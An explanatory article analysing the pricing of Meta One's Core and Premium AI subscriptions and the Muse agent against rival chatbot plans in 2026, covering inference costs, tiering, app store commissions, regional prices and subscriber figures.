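# Meta One pricing compared with rival consumer chatbot subscriptions in 2026

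## How consumer chatbots charge their users

A consumer chatbot is an AI program that answers questions in ordinary language, usually through a phone app or a website. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Google runs Gemini, xAI runs Grok, ByteDance runs Doubao in China, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, runs Meta AI. All five companies offer some use for free and sell monthly subscriptions to people who want more. Meta announced its first paid plans for Meta AI in May 2026, at $7.99 and $19.99 a month, more than three years after OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT. Whether those prices are high or low depends partly on what rivals charge, how much Meta spends on answering questions, and how much of the fee an app store keeps.

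### What an answer costs

A chatbot composes each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token takes a fresh pass through a model with billions of numerical parameters. A web page, by comparison, is more or less finished before anyone requests it, so sending it to one more reader costs almost nothing. Chatbots run on GPUs, expensive chips in short supply, and a GPU that is busy with one person's question has less capacity for another's. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, called GPUs "zero sum" in BG2Pod's podcast interview *ChatGPT* (2026) and said that pure software businesses don't really face this constraint.

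Companies rarely publish what an answer costs them. The nearest substitute comes from researchers who run freely downloadable models on the same sort of chips and measure the electricity used. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary conversational answer used 184 joules on average. When the models reasoned at length before answering a hard problem, they used an average of 4,625 joules, 25 times as much.

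Most of that gap comes from length, since the reasoning answers used about ten times as many tokens. The rest comes from memory, because a model stores data on the whole exchange in the chip's memory. When answers are long, the chip can serve fewer users at once, and each token takes more energy. On Qwen 3 32B, one GPU could handle 512 ordinary conversations at once but only 128 reasoning ones. Reasoning answers there were 11 times longer and took about twice the energy per token, so each answer took 23 times the energy.

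Part of the difference comes from the questions, though, because hard problems need longer answers even without reasoning. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, kept the questions and the model the same and switched reasoning on or off. Across 44 such pairs, switching it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7. They also capped the length of answers, which may have lowered the ratio. The factor of 25 therefore roughly compares small talk with hard reasoning, while 3.7 is closer to the effect of the switch alone on test questions. Meta calls this kind of setting thinking mode.

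The electricity is cheap, since a kilowatt-hour would run the chips for nearly 800 of those long reasoning answers. The cost is mostly the chip's time, and the prices that AI companies charge software developers are a better guide to that. Google charges developers $3.75 per million output tokens for one of its Flash models until the end of 2026, and $7.50 after that, with thinking tokens counted as output. At the 2026 price, a conversational answer of the average length that Chung and colleagues measured (717 tokens) comes to about a quarter of a cent, and a reasoning answer of 6,988 tokens comes to 2.6 cents. Ten such reasoning answers a day would come to $7.86 a month, nearly the whole of a $7.99 subscription. This estimate is rough because the token counts come from other companies' models, the calculation leaves out the cost of processing the question, and Google's own cost may be well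 below its list price.

Pictures and video cost still more. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed developer prices of $30 per million tokens for image output, eight times Google's price for text, and $0.10 a second for video from the Sora 2 model. At that rate a ten-second clip cost a dollar, and eight clips would have used up a $7.99 subscription. Video also uses more energy. Chung and colleagues found that generating one video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules, depending on the model, resolution and number of frames. The lower figure is about the energy used for 140 ordinary chat answers.

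A flat monthly fee is risky for a seller with costs like these because the heaviest users cost the most to serve. In an early case, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally set the price of the company's most expensive plan and expected a profit, but subscribers used it far more than the company had foreseen. Turley has since compared an unlimited chatbot plan to an unlimited electricity plan, which nobody sells. The cost of a given answer keeps falling, but Turley says demand has kept rising as prices fall.

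### One service in several versions

Companies usually sell the same chatbot in several tiers, or versions at different prices. The free tier has a small usage allowance, which is how much a person can use the AI before having to wait or upgrade. Paid tiers raise the allowance, unlock better models, or both. In the United States, a low tier costs roughly $8 a month, a standard tier roughly $20, and a top tier about $100 or more.

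Limits keep costs down, but a company would have reason to offer several versions even if answers were free to produce. Suppose a chatbot has three users: a light user who would pay up to $5 a month, a regular user who would pay up to $10, and a heavy user who would pay up to $30. At a single price of $5, all three subscribe and the company earns $15 a month. At $10, two subscribe and it earns $20. At $30, only the heavy user subscribes and it earns $30. The best single price is therefore $30, but it excludes the regular user, who would have paid $10.

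If the company adds a second version at $10 with a cap on messages, it would ideally collect $30 from the heavy user and $10 from the light user. But the heavy user can also buy the $10 version, so the price of the full version depends on how much the cap would bother that person. If the capped version is worth $12 to the heavy user, buying it for $10 leaves a gain of $2. The full version has to leave the same gain, so the company can charge at most $28 for it. The total is $38, which is still more than $30.

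If the cap is so loose that the capped version is worth $25 to the heavy user, the company can charge no more than $15 for the full version. Total revenue then drops to $25, and the company would do better to sell one version at $30. A low tier raises revenue only if heavy users find it restrictive. Makers of ordinary software have to weaken the cheap version deliberately to get this effect, whereas a cap on a chatbot also saves computing.

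The light user stays on the free tier in either case, paying nothing but costing the company money. The company hopes some free users will upgrade later. Apple's *Auto-renewable subscriptions*, a guide for app developers, suggests prompting people to subscribe as they near their monthly limit.

When OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, it had too many free users to serve them all, so it put the model behind its $20 plan. Later it had a version that was far easier to run and made that version free. Turley told BG2Pod that this raised both revenue and the share of users who kept coming back, although by the simple arithmetic above OpenAI should have lost subscribers. Turley gave no figures, but the claim is plausible for a young product. The three-user example assumes that people know what they would pay for a good model, and people who have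 never used one don't know that.

### Terms for comparing plans

A service's conversion rate is the share of its users who pay. Average revenue per user, or ARPU, is revenue over a stated period divided by the number of users. If a chatbot has a million users and 3% of them pay $7.99 a month, it takes in $239,700 a month and its monthly ARPU is 24 cents. If it charged $19.99 instead and 1% paid, ARPU would be 20 cents. The cheaper plan brings in more money in this example, but the company has three times as many subscribers to serve. Some companies divide by paying users only, which would make ARPU $7.99 instead of 24 cents, so an ARPU figure is hard to interpret without knowing which users it counts.

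A bundle is several products sold together for one price. It works best when customers value the products differently. For example, one person might be willing to pay $8 for a chatbot and $2 for online storage, while another would pay $2 for the chatbot and $8 for the storage. A company selling the products separately can earn at most $16, by charging $8 for each and selling one to each person. If it sells them as a $10 bundle, both people will buy it and the company will earn $20.

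Localized pricing means charging different prices for the same plan in different countries. If the three users in the earlier example lived in three countries, the company could charge them $5, $10 and $30 for the same service and collect $45, as long as nobody subscribed from abroad. App stores make this easy to set up. Apple, for example, lets developers choose from 800 price points and set a separate price in each territory.

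A merchant commission is a fee that a seller pays to the service that brought about a sale. A chatbot that helped someone find a $100 pair of shoes might collect a few dollars from the shop, while the user paid nothing extra. Advertising revenue also comes from someone other than the user.

### What the app stores take

Many people subscribe inside a phone app, where Apple or Google handles the payment and keeps a share. On a $7.99 plan, a 15% fee leaves the chatbot company $6.79 and a 30% fee leaves it $5.59, before tax. The rate depends on the phone, the country and sometimes how long the customer has subscribed.

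Apple's standard commission is 30% of the price during a subscriber's first year and 15% after that. Regulators have pushed the rate down in some places. AppleInsider reported that it fell to 25% in China in March 2026, with 12% for renewals after the first year. Apple (2026) has set out new terms for the European Union with a 26% commission, falling to 15% after a year.

In *Expanded billing choice and lower fees on Google Play*, Feng (2026) announced a lower fee of 10% on all auto-renewing subscriptions, plus 5% if the customer pays through Google's billing system. These rates took effect in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area on 30 June 2026. Google has scheduled them for 30 September 2027 in most other countries, including Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, where Meta first tested its plans.

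| How the customer pays | Fee in first year | Left from $7.99 | Fee after first year | Left from $7.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in-app purchase, standard terms | 30% | $5.59 | 15% | $6.79 |
| Apple in-app purchase, new EU terms | 26% | $5.91 | 15% | $6.79 |
| Apple in-app purchase, China | 25% | $5.99 | 12% | $7.03 |
| US iPhone app, through a link to the seller's website | 0% for now | $7.99 | 0% for now | $7.99 |
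| Google Play billing (US, UK, EEA) | 15% | $6.79 | 15% | $6.79 |
| Google Play app, other billing (US, UK, EEA) | 10% | $7.19 | 10% | $7.19 |

The zero in the table results from a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. In 2021 Epic won an order that made Apple let US apps link to outside payment pages. Apple did so but charged a commission on those purchases, and in April 2025 the judge found it in contempt and barred the fee (MacRumors, 2026). For now, a chatbot company that sends American iPhone users to its website keeps everything except what the card processor takes. This could change. According to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), an appeals court has since ruled that Apple may charge something for its necessary costs once the lower court approves a rate, and Apple has proposed 15%, or 10% on subscription renewals. The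 Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027.

On a low tier, a 30% fee is large relative to the cost of answering. At Google's 2026 developer price, $7.99 covers about 305 long reasoning answers, and the $5.59 left after the fee covers about 213.

### Where $20 a month came from

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free demonstration and meant to shut it down after a month. So many people used it that the service kept failing. Turley told BG2Pod that subscriptions began as a way of "gracefully turning users away" when the system was full, while letting those who really needed it pay to get in.

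OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (1 February 2023) announced a $20-a-month subscription that gave users access at peak times, faster responses and early use of new features. OpenAI said the revenue would help support free access.

OpenAI does not seem to have based the price on its costs. Altman, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, recalled that OpenAI tested $20 and $42, that people found $42 a little too much, and that this was not a rigorous pricing study. Turley remembers hurriedly posting a Google Form on Discord, a chat platform, because the service kept going down. In *Inside ChatGPT*, the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky identified the form as a Van Westendorp survey, which uses four standard questions to find the prices at which a product would seem too expensive, expensive but worth considering, a bargain, or so cheap as to be suspect. The two accounts are broadly consistent, and neither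 suggests a careful sample. People who answered a chatbot survey on Discord in the product's first weeks were probably keener on it than the general public.

Other companies then adopted the same price. In a part of the Rachitsky interview transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison, Turley said OpenAI had been debating a slightly higher price and wondered whether it had "erased a bunch of market cap", since so many rivals copied the $20. OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Plus?* still lists the price as $20 a month, though the plan now includes higher message limits and a wider choice of models. The low tiers at about $8 came later.

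## Meta One: from a three-country test to a global launch

On 27 May 2026, Meta announced a low tier, Meta One Plus, at $7.99 a month and a standard tier, Meta One Premium, at $19.99. The new Meta One brand also covers paid extras for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. A Meta spokesperson described Plus as a plan for people who often make images and videos with Meta AI or rely on it for extended reasoning, according to *Meta to sell AI chatbot subscriptions to offset spending*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. Premium would allow more use of the same features.

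Meta first tested the plans in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. Bloomberg implied that they were already arriving there, but Tolomia (2026), in *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp*, dated the start of the tests to June. June is probably right, since Meta announced in the 29 June entry of its *AI glasses release notes* (2026) that it was "gradually rolling out" the subscription, and the technology site Thurrott reported on 1 July that Premium had launched in select markets in June.

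Meta then renamed Plus to Core, apparently without announcing the change. Its help pages still used the old name in early July, but its overview of the plans had the new one by 26 July. "Plus" was an awkward name for a bundle that includes Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus, which may be why Meta dropped it.

Meta One launched globally on 15 September. According to Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026), monthly prices would start at $2.99 for a single app plan, $7.99 for an individual bundle and $14.99 for a creator or business bundle. The price of the low tier had not changed since May. Two days later, CNN Indonesia's *Layanan Berlangganan Meta One Rilis di Indonesia, Intip Harga Paketnya* (2026) reported the launch in Indonesia, and Indian newspapers were giving prices in rupees.

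Meta One's global launch did not reach every country at once. On 4 December, Meta's help page for Core still opened with a notice that Meta One was in limited testing. The Premium page had the same notice in late November, along with a line further down about Meta One becoming available globally. The notice may be out of date, but the line about global availability also describes a launch in progress. Neither page lists the countries.

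### What Core and Premium include

Core includes the three app plans and a larger AI allowance than free users get. The app plans are mostly cosmetic, offering custom icons and themes, previews of other people's stories, and extra ways to organise chats. Premium includes everything in Core, with an even larger AI allowance. Both allowances apply to creating and editing images and videos with what Meta calls advanced models.

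Meta explains on a help page about AI usage that each subscriber has one monthly allowance, shared across all the profiles linked to the same account. It refreshes at the start of each billing cycle. Any unused allowance expires then, and subscribers can't give it away or resell it. A person who cancels can keep using what is left until the paid month ends.

Free users have a daily limit instead of a monthly one, so the two are hard to compare. Suppose free users could make two videos a day (an invented figure), or 60 in a 30-day month. A paid allowance of 50 videos a month wouldn't help someone willing to spread their videos out like that, but it would help a lot if they wanted to make 30 on one Saturday for a wedding. However, a subscriber who uses up the allowance in the first week has to wait for the next billing cycle or move to a bigger plan, while a free user who runs out can try again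 the next day.

A monthly allowance limits how much any one subscriber can cost Meta, which protects the company from the kind of loss OpenAI made on its $200 plan. The no-rollover rule also limits Meta's costs, because light users can't save their unused allowance for later months.

Meta declined to give Bloomberg the usage limits for either plan, saying only that Premium's were meaningfully larger. Meta's help pages still didn't list the limits in November, so someone comparing Core with a rival's plan can't tell how much usage Core's price buys.

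Meta did publish one limit, for a feature of its smart glasses. Conversation focus amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is facing, which helps in a noisy restaurant. Thurrott's *Meta Introduces Monthly Usage Limit for an Accessibility Feature* reported on 1 July that Meta planned to give everyone three free hours a month and Premium subscribers 15. Owners were angry, partly because the feature runs on the glasses themselves and works without an internet connection, so extra hours use none of Meta's GPUs. Meta was deliberately weakening the free version to sell a more expensive one, as makers of ordinary software do.

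The limit lasted less than a month. Android Authority's *Meta hits pause on controversial smart glasses subscription plans* (2026) reported on 27 July that Meta had paused the test. A spokesperson, Tyler Yee, defended the principle, arguing that Meta keeps its glasses at accessible prices by charging "power users for expanded use of premium features". Meta calls the feature free in *How to use conversation focus on AI glasses* but warns that it may require a subscription in future. By September Meta was again saying that Meta One would come to the glasses soon.

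Payment goes through Apple or Google, and Apple's standard first-year fee leaves Meta $13.99 of Premium's $19.99. Sending American iPhone users to a website would avoid the fee, but in late November Meta's overview page still described signing up on the web as something the company was working on. (Its pages for the two individual plans already listed the web as an option, so this may have been changing.)

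### Whether Meta dropped Thinking mode

In May, Fox Business' *Meta rolls out paid subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* listed reasoning beside image and video generation among the features that both AI plans would extend. UploadVR's *Subscription Now Required For Longer Access To Some Meta Glasses Features* quoted Meta's plan page as it stood around 1 July, which listed Thinking mode under both Plus and Premium. BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money* instead described a "Deep Thinking mode" as a Premium addition, which doesn't match Meta's list.

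By late November, Thinking mode was no longer on the list. Meta's pages for Core and Premium and its overview of all the plans listed only images and video as examples of what the AI allowance covers.

Meta's help page about AI usage seems to contradict this, because on 26 August it still listed more Thinking mode as a subscriber benefit. But the page also used the lower plan's old name, Plus, and was marked as last updated seven weeks earlier, in early July. By 26 July, the overview page used the name Core and no longer listed Thinking mode. The most likely explanation is that Meta renamed the plan and removed the benefit at about the same time, in July, and forgot to update the usage page.

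Meta dropped Thinking mode from what it advertises, but it is unclear whether subscribers lost anything. The current pages promise more use of eligible features "such as" the image and video models, so others may be included. Meta may still allow subscribers more reasoning without mentioning it, or it may have relaxed the limit for everybody and had no extra reasoning left to sell. People who subscribe today can count only on more use of the image and video models.

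Core has changed somewhat since Meta announced it, which affects any comparison with other chatbots. Reuters reported that basic use of Meta AI would stay free. People who mostly type questions and read the answers can already do most of that for free, and Core, as Meta describes it, offers them little beyond some Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp extras.

### The plans still have advertising

Meta One doesn't appear to remove ads, although some early reports said it did. Miller (2026), in *Meta Introduces Meta One Subscription Service for Ad-Free Experience*, wrote that subscribers could use Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp without ads. Meta doesn't mention this in its benefit lists for Core and Premium or in its description of the app plans they include, and it would surely advertise ad-free use if it offered it.

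It is also financially implausible that Core would remove ads. Meta sold more than $55 billion of advertising in the first quarter of 2026, and about 3.6 billion people used its apps each day, which comes to roughly $5.10 a month per daily user. If Core removed the ads, the $5.59 left after Apple's fee would replace that income and leave about 50 cents for all the images and video. The actual remainder would probably be smaller, because $5.10 is a world average and advertisers pay far more to reach Americans. People who like Instagram enough to pay for extras probably also see more ads than most.

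### What the AI part costs

Core's price doesn't show how much Meta charges for AI, because Core costs less than the other subscriptions it includes. According to Tolomia, Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus cost $3.99 a month each and WhatsApp Plus costs $2.99, for a total of $10.97. Core includes all three and an AI allowance for $7.99, which is $2.98 less.

What a buyer really pays for the AI depends on which app plans that person would have bought anyway:

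| App plans the buyer already wants | Cost if bought separately | Extra cost of choosing Core |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $7.99 |
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | $5.00 |
| Instagram Plus or Facebook Plus | $3.99 | $4.00 |
| WhatsApp Plus and one of the others | $6.98 | $1.01 |
| Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus | $7.98 | $0.01 |
| All three | $10.97 | Saves $2.98 |

Core costs $7.99, one cent more than Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus bought separately, and adds WhatsApp Plus and the AI allowance. Almost anyone who wants both Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus would choose Core, even if they cared little about AI. Someone who only wants to make videos pays the same price for a bundle that includes custom icons.

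Meta's customers probably value the parts of this bundle very differently. EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* cites a survey by the research firm in which nine in ten American internet users had heard of Meta AI but only 28.3% had tried it. Many people who would never pay for the chatbot might pay for something on Instagram. If they choose Core because it is the cheapest way to get two app plans, they still count as AI subscribers. High Core subscriber numbers would therefore be weak evidence that people want to pay for Meta AI.

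If Meta sold an apps-only bundle, the difference between its price and Core's would be the price of the AI. Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, told Bloomberg in May that people would be able to buy the three app plans together. Meta's November overview lists only Core and Premium as bundles for individuals, so Core may be the bundle she meant.

The step from Core to Premium is easier to interpret because both contain the same app plans. According to Meta's current list of benefits, the extra $12 pays only for more AI use. At the price OpenAI charged developers for Sora 2 video in August, $12 would have bought twelve ten-second clips. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, since Meta's own costs may be much lower and Apple's fee takes $3.60 of the $12 in the first year.

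With the size of the two allowances, one could work backwards from that $12 to a price for the AI in Core. If Premium's allowance were four times Core's, the extra $12 would buy three more Core-sized allowances at $4 each. The AI in Core would then account for about $4 of its price and the three app plans for the other $3.99. If Premium's allowance were only three times as large, the AI would account for $6 and the apps for $1.99. (This assumes that Meta gives no discount for quantity, which sellers often do.)

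For someone who cares only about AI, Premium is better value per image or video only if its allowance is more than 2.5 times as large as Core's, because it costs 2.5 times as much. Meta describes the allowance as "meaningfully" larger, which isn't specific enough for buyers to make that comparison.

### Prices in other countries

In Japan, the reported prices of the three app plans total 877 yen a month, while Core, which bundles them with an AI allowance, costs 949 yen. A Japanese customer who wants all three plans therefore pays 72 yen more for the bundle, whereas an American saves $2.98. Meta promises on its help page that the bundle includes the app plans "at a discounted price compared to subscribing separately", but in Japan that is true only for customers who value the AI allowance at more than 72 yen.

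The reversal happens because Meta cut the price of the app plans more than that of Core. For each dollar Americans pay, Japanese customers pay about 80 yen for the three app plans and about 119 yen for Core.

India shows the same pattern more strongly. The New Indian Express' *Meta introduces ‘Meta One’ unified subscription model across apps* (2026) gives monthly prices of ₹79 and up for a single app plan, ₹549 for Core and ₹1,950 for Premium. Dividing each by the American price shows how much of a discount Indians get on one plan compared with another, whatever the exchange rate happens to be:

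| | US price | Indian price | Rupees per US dollar of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest app plan | $2.99 | ₹79 | 26 |
| Core | $7.99 | ₹549 | 69 |
| Premium | $19.99 | ₹1,950 | 98 |
| Step from Core to Premium | $12.00 | ₹1,401 | 117 |

A dollar was worth about 90 rupees at the start of 2026. At that rate, the cheapest app plan in India cost less than a third of the American price, and Core cost about a quarter less than in the United States. Premium cost slightly more in India, and upgrading from Core to Premium for the extra AI use cost about 30% more. Taxes may explain some of this, because app-store prices normally include tax in India and not in the United States, but they can't explain why the discount varies so much between plans.

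Costs might explain why the discount shrinks as AI makes up more of the plan. Another custom icon costs Meta almost nothing, so even 79 rupees is nearly all profit after the app store takes its share. But a video needs the same GPU time whether the customer is in Mumbai or Ohio, so a company that discounted it deeply could lose money on every heavy user.

The business plans don't fit this explanation. Meta sells four of them to creators and companies (Essential, Advanced, Expert and Max), with verified badges, human support, cloud storage and more AI use. Prices start at $14.99 a month and, according to *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (Bell, 2026), reach $499. In India they range from ₹639 to ₹20,990, or about 42 rupees per dollar, even for Max, which has the largest AI allowance.

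Meta may expect small Indian businesses to be sensitive to price and the few individuals who want Premium to be well off. It may also expect businesses to leave much of their AI allowance unused. The prices alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart from the one about costs.

### Fifteen million subscriptions and trials

When Meta launched Meta One globally, it said the service had already reached 15 million "subscriptions and trials", in Reuters' words. The figure combines the two, so it is not a count of paying customers.

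Most obviously, the 15 million figure may include people on free trials, who have paid nothing yet and may never do so. Meta offers some first-time subscribers a trial, according to its billing page, and then charges them automatically unless they have cancelled. The figure also covers the whole Meta One brand, so a WhatsApp Plus subscription at $2.99 may count for as much as Premium at $19.99 or a business plan at $499. Someone who bought Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus separately may count twice. "Reached" could mean 15 million active on one day or 15 million sign-ups since the start, including people who have since left.

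Even on generous assumptions, the revenue would be small for a company of Meta's size. If all 15 million paid the American price for Core, they would bring in $120 million a month before app-store fees, or about $1.4 billion a year. If they all paid $2.99, it would be $45 million a month. Trials and low local prices could put the true revenue below even that, though subscribers to the business plans would raise it. Meta's advertising brought in more than $18 billion a month in the first quarter, so the higher estimate is less than 0.7% of that. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has pledged at least $600 billion for AI infrastructure over the next few years.

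Dividing 15 million by Meta's 3.6 billion daily users gives 0.4%, but this is a poor estimate of the conversion rate. The 15 million includes people who don't pay, and the 3.6 billion includes people in countries where Meta One wasn't yet on sale.

For the AI plans, the test countries are a better guide. Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia together have about 36 million people, including children. If Core and Premium subscribers in those countries made up even half of the 15 million, more than one person in five would have had to sign up within about three months. Meta may have added other countries to the test over the summer, but unless it added many, most of the 15 million were probably subscriptions to, or trials of, something other than the AI plans.

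## Muse: Meta's agent at $20 and $100 a month

Meta launched Muse, a separate product, on 8 September 2026, a week before Meta One went global. It is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks such as booking or buying as well as answering questions. Meta offered it only in the United States at first, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

Users message Muse their requests in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can open a web browser, fill out forms, send email, book travel and negotiate, for example to lower a bill. It keeps working after users close the app and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval. It pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number to hide the customer's real card details. Muse is supposed to check with the user before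 it sends an email or buys anything.

### Why an agent costs more to run than a chatbot

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine, an isolated share of a server that works like a separate computer. It has its own browser and stores the user's data and passwords. A second agent, called Sentinel, runs on the same machine and has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta presents this arrangement as a security measure, since no user's agent can reach another's. It also requires Meta to provide storage, memory and processor time for every user, on top of the GPUs that run the AI model. Muse may keep running between requests, for example to check for cheaper flights overnight, whereas a chatbot runs only when it is answering a question.

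Running the model probably costs more than running the virtual machine. An agent works in a loop. The model reads a web page, chooses an action such as clicking a button, and reads the resulting page, repeating this until the task is done. At each step it usually has to process everything it has read so far. If each step adds 5,000 tokens (an invented figure), the model processes about 1 million tokens in a 20-step task and 4.1 million in a 40-step one, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Keeping earlier pages in the chip's memory greatly reduces the computation needed to reread them but leaves less room for other users.

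### What the plans include

The launch prices come from Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta gave no figures in its own announcement, saying only that Muse is free for most of what people need and that those who want to do more can subscribe. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions help cover the computing costs of "real power users".

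The $20 plan includes 500 million "Muse tokens" a week and the $100 plan includes 3 billion, according to *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report. Subscribers can also have Muse phone American businesses. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that this feature had opened to all paying US users after a limited test that began in September.

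| | Free | $20 plan | $100 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse tokens per week | Limited | 500 million | 3 billion |
| Price per billion tokens, if the subscriber uses them all | | About $9.20 | About $7.70 |
| Phone calls to US businesses | No | Yes | Yes |

At Google's developer price of $3.75 per million output tokens, the $20 plan's weekly allowance of 500 million tokens would cost $1,875. Meta can't be giving that much away for $20 a month, so most of the tokens are presumably cheap rereading of the kind described above. With the invented figures, the allowance would cover about 120 forty-step tasks a week, which is generous but plausible. Meta may also count a "Muse token" differently from an ordinary one, and it can expect most subscribers to use only part of their allowance. The token counts are therefore a poor basis for comparing Muse with rival plans.

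Muse's two plans can be compared by their token allowances, whereas Meta One's limits are undisclosed. The $100 plan costs five times as much as the $20 plan and includes six times as many tokens, so each token costs about 17% less. The allowance resets weekly, so a subscriber who runs out waits at most a week, while a Meta One subscriber might wait longer.

Calls may be less useful than they sound, because many businesses hang up on AI callers, as Owen noted, again citing TechCrunch. Reserving calls for subscribers is still sensible, because the model uses computing power throughout each call, including while on hold.

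Muse's $20 plan costs one cent more than Meta One Premium, but the two plans seem to be unrelated. Meta doesn't mention Meta One in its announcement of Muse, and it describes Premium's AI allowance in terms of images and video. Subscribing to both would apparently cost $39.99 a month.

Meta has also changed the model behind Muse. The agent launched on Muse Spark, which Meta then called its most capable model. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) reports that on 12 October Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and a more powerful variant, Muse Wonder Full. Meta wants people to pay partly for better models, so Wonder gives it something to sell besides extra tokens.

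### Ten million users in six weeks

Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. About 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, use it on any given day, according to the transcript, Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of adopters use Muse daily, which is a stronger claim. If everybody opened Muse once every four days, 25% would use it on any given day, but nobody would use it daily.

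Zuckerberg added that this was more than twice the starting level of Threads, Meta's rival to X. He presumably meant the share of people who keep coming back rather than the number of users, since Threads gained 100 million sign-ups in its first week.

Shopping is the most common use. More than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. Volumes were so high in the first week that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits. A typical order may be much smaller than the average, though, because a few plane tickets would raise the average a lot. For example, nine $50 orders and one $1,600 flight average $205. Meta's potential income also depends on how often people buy.

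Meta has been slow to offer Muse elsewhere. It was available in four countries by November, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped*, and people in India could only join a waiting list. Computing costs are probably a large part of the reason. *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that Zuckerberg plans to make Muse ten times more compute-efficient within a year and hopes for high profits within several years. Payments may be another obstacle, because Stripe announced the Link connection for American consumers.

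Meta as a whole invested almost $35 billion in the third quarter, mostly in servers, data centres and networks, and had negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion. It expects to invest $135 billion to $145 billion over the full year, about twice as much as in 2025. This spending supports all of Meta's services, so it doesn't show what Muse costs, but it does make it harder for Meta to run an expensive free product for long.

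### How Meta plans to make money from Muse

Meta usually builds a large audience first and looks for revenue later. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked on the call whether that approach could work for an agent with much higher costs. Zuckerberg answered that Meta would work on making money "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*. Meta can delay making money from an app like Threads at little cost, but each additional Muse user adds to its computing bill.

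In the business model Zuckerberg described, most people use Muse for free, and businesses pay Meta a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. People can subscribe for more usage or more advanced models, and businesses can subscribe for extra features.

Muse has no ads, and Meta has promised not to share conversations with its ad systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, pointed out that this promise rests on company policy, since Meta is still able to see the data. Meta has said it will release a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds.

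If Meta charged merchants a 3% commission (the real rate could be quite different), it would earn $6 on a $200 order of physical goods. Apple takes no share of such purchases, so Meta would keep the full $6. A $20 monthly subscription bought through an iPhone app leaves Meta $14 a month in the first year, after Apple's standard 30% fee. A free user who placed three of these orders in a month would bring in $18, more than the subscriber.

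Commissions look better still across all users, because far more people shop than are likely to subscribe. If 3 out of 100 users subscribe at $20 a month, they bring in $42 a month after Apple's fee. If 25 of the 100 shop and each places one $200 order a month, commissions bring in $150. Even if they order only once every three months, commissions average $50 a month, slightly more than the subscriptions.

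It is unclear whether that would cover the cost of the free users. If a free user costs Meta $5 a month, which is also an assumption, Meta would need the commission on ten orders to cover the $60 annual cost. If Zuckerberg achieves the tenfold gain in efficiency and the cost falls in proportion, the same user would cost $6 a year, which is the commission on one order.

Zuckerberg wants Muse to do much more than cover its costs. He said Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user and that he expects Muse to exceed this over time. At a 3% commission, earning an average of $300 a year from each user would take $10,000 of shopping per user. If only a quarter of users shopped, each would have to spend $40,000. Subscriptions wouldn't be enough either, because even if every user paid $20 a month, Meta would collect only $240 a year from each, before fees. His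 forecast therefore seems to need a much higher commission, far more shopping, or substantial income from business subscriptions.

Merchants also have to agree to pay. At present Muse can visit a shop's website as a human customer would and pay with a one-time card, so the shop gets the sale even without an arrangement with Meta. Some businesses don't want customers to use agents at all. Axios reported that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

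Meta's answer is the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard it is developing with partners including Shopify and Walmart. It would let a customer's agent deal directly and securely with a business's agent. Meta could then identify the sales it brought about, which it must do before it can charge for them. Direct exchanges should also take fewer steps than clicking through web pages, and so use less computing. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, conceded that adoption "will likely be uneven", according to Osmonbekov, because businesses worry about losing their relationship with customers. Merchants will also want to know whether Muse brought them an additional sale or merely took a cut of one they would have made anyway.

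### Starting in the United States

After testing Meta One in three small markets, Meta launched Muse, which costs more to run, directly in the United States, where Meta earns far more per user. So Meta doesn't always start its paid AI products in small markets.

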